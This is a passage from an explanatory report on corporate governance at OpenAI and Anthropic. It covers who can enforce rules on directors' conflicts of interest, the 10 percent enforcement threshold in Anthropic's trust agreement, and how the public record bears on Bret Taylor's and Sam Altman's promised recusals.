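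No official inquiry into the interests of Anthropic's directors appears to have become public. Several better-known investigations of AI developers concern other matters. *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (Condon, 2026) describes an investigation by a group of states into possible harm to OpenAI's users. In October the FTC demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, privacy and safeguards, according to *OpenAI Report Card*.

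### Who can enforce which rule

Getting evidence is difficult, and many of the people who could discover that a board broke a rule have no power to enforce it.

| Who | What they can enforce | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | Directors' duties to the company | Must usually show that the board can't judge the claim fairly |
| California and Delaware attorneys general | The duties of the OpenAI Foundation's directors, and the conditions of the 2025 reorganisation | May choose not to act |
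| FTC and Justice Department | The ban on interlocking directorates | Covers only competing companies |
| SEC | Disclosure rules | Can't decide whether a deal was a good one |
| Anthropic's trustees, the company, its founders' company, and large outside shareholders | The agreement governing the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Outside shareholders need 10 percent of certain votes |
| Customers and the public | None of these | Can complain to officials |

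If a director's self-interested deal harms the company, the claim belongs to the company, and its board normally decides whether to sue. A shareholder can sue on the company's behalf by showing that at least half the directors couldn't judge the claim impartially. The shareholder must have owned shares when the harm occurred, and any money recovered goes to the company. If the board followed the steps in Section 144, the claim will probably fail.

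Delaware also sets a minimum shareholding for suits claiming that a PBC's directors failed to balance its three interests properly. The people suing must own 2 percent of the shares or, at a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. OpenAI was worth roughly $850 billion in May, according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman's personal investments face political scrutiny ahead of OpenAI's planned IPO*. At that value, its shareholders would need $17 billion of shares to sue, whereas Anthropic's need only $2 million. An ordinary claim that directors approved an unfair contract with a colleague's company has no such minimum.

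The attorneys general can demand the Foundation's records and take its directors to court, so they could check a recusal more easily than any shareholder. Their main weakness is that nobody can make them check. In May 2026, the campaign behind *OpenAI Report Card* wrote to California's attorney general that OpenAI's board structure did not have enough safeguards for independent oversight, but it could only ask him to act.

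The SEC can punish an individual director for hiding a relationship that could compromise their independence. In 2024 James Craigie, a former director of the consumer goods company Church & Dwight, agreed to pay $175,000 to settle charges that he had concealed a close friendship with one of its executives while the company described him as independent.

### The 10 percent rule at Anthropic

The trust agreement that Anthropic filed in October sets a much higher threshold for outside shareholders. Sharma explains that an investor or group can enforce it only if they hold at least 10 percent of the voting power of the "Non-Trust Voting Shares", have held that much continuously for a year, and keep it throughout the lawsuit. The calculation excludes the trustees' shares and the founders' Class F share.

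Amazon's and Google's nonvoting shares probably don't count either. If their combined stake is 28.4 percent and all the other shares count, 10 percent of the relevant votes is about 7.2 percent of the company. At the $1.5 trillion valuation expected before the share sale, a stake that size would cost about $107 billion. The public bought about $82 billion of shares in the sale, excluding the underwriters' extra shares, so on these figures all those buyers together would have fallen short. None of them could meet the one-year condition before November 2027.

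The 10 percent threshold protects the trustees from investors who might sue to press for faster releases. But an ordinary shareholder has to rely on the trustees, Anthropic or the founders' company, which can enforce the agreement without meeting the threshold and are the parties an outsider would most likely want to challenge. If the trustees ignored a term and the company and founders didn't object, a pension fund with $10 billion of shares could do nothing under the agreement. It could still request records or sue over a breach of the directors' duties, since the threshold applies only to enforcing the trust.

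Amending the trust is a separate power. A large enough majority of shareholders can do it, and the required majority grows over time, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance.

### People without a route

Ordinary customers can't use any of these powers, even if a director's conflict harms them. A bank that suspects BNY of getting earlier access to models through Robin Vince's board seat has no right to see OpenAI's minutes. People harmed by a model that a board released too early have no right to see the minutes either. They may be able to sue over the harm itself, but under Delaware law a PBC's directors owe no duty to people merely because those people have an interest in its public benefit. Someone whose pension fund holds OpenAI or Anthropic shares usually depends on the fund to act, because the fund is the shareholder.

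Large customers can partly make up for this in their contracts, though a person paying $20 a month can't negotiate such terms. Sharma suggests that companies buying AI negotiate for notice when promised protections change, a right to have problems fixed and, where feasible, a way to leave the contract. A bank that competes with BNY could also ask OpenAI to promise to keep the bank's product plans out of any papers Vince can open, and to have an outside auditor confirm this every year.

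### Ranking the evidence

The table ranks the evidence an outsider might find, from weakest to strongest. It applies this ranking to Bret Taylor's promise to step out of decisions that overlap with his company, Sierra, and to Altman's statement that he stays out of discussions where he could have a conflict.

| Evidence | Taylor and Sierra | Altman and his investments |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A general promise to step out | Yes | Yes |
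| 2. A published list of subjects the director will avoid | None found | None found |
| 3. A statement saying who negotiated and approved a particular deal | None found | For the Reddit licence only |
| 4. The same facts in a public securities filing | Not yet | Not yet |
| 5. Minutes showing when the director left and which papers the secretary withheld | Not public | Not public |
| 6. Minutes that also show the other directors refusing the deal or changing its price | Not public | Not public |

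Anyone can make a promise, and it is hard to catch someone breaking one. If the promise lists the subjects it covers, colleagues can notice a breach. A statement about a particular deal identifies people who could contradict it, and a false statement in a securities filing can bring legal penalties. Minutes are stronger evidence because the secretary writes them soon after the meeting and the directors who attended approve them, but they can still omit things.

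The strongest evidence that a board follows its rules is a decision to refuse or reprice a deal with a director's company, because it leaves that company worse off. For example, the other directors might reduce the discount the company requested to the one similar customers get. A single refusal could be for show, so an investigator should look at several years of deals. A board that has never refused a deal may have received only good offers, so it is important to compare the terms with those other customers get.

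### What the record shows about Taylor and Altman

Taylor's promise is still at the first level, almost three years after he made it. The public record doesn't show whether he has left any discussion of Frontier (OpenAI's platform for business agents), which papers he received, or who at OpenAI approved Sierra as a partner. A shareholder could ask for the minutes of the meetings on Frontier, but the overlap between OpenAI and Sierra probably isn't a credible basis for suspecting wrongdoing.

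Altman reaches the third level for one deal, the Reddit licence. OpenAI has said nothing as specific about Helion or the chipmaker Cerebras, so the "full disclosure" Altman promised in 2023 has not extended to the public, though he may have told the other directors everything.

Altman's reported proposal that OpenAI invest $500 million in Helion is harder to assess. The deal would have valued Helion at roughly $35 billion, according to the Journal's account in the House Oversight Committee's letter. At the price Thrive Capital paid in June 2026, OpenAI's stake would have been worth about $220 million. Objections inside the company reportedly stopped the deal, but no public minutes show that the board refused it.

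Two OpenAI directors, Altman and D'Angelo, own shares in Cerebras, one of the company's suppliers. *OpenAI Report Card* puts the Cerebras contract at $20 billion, twice the figure reported in January. Outsiders cannot tell whether either director voted on it.
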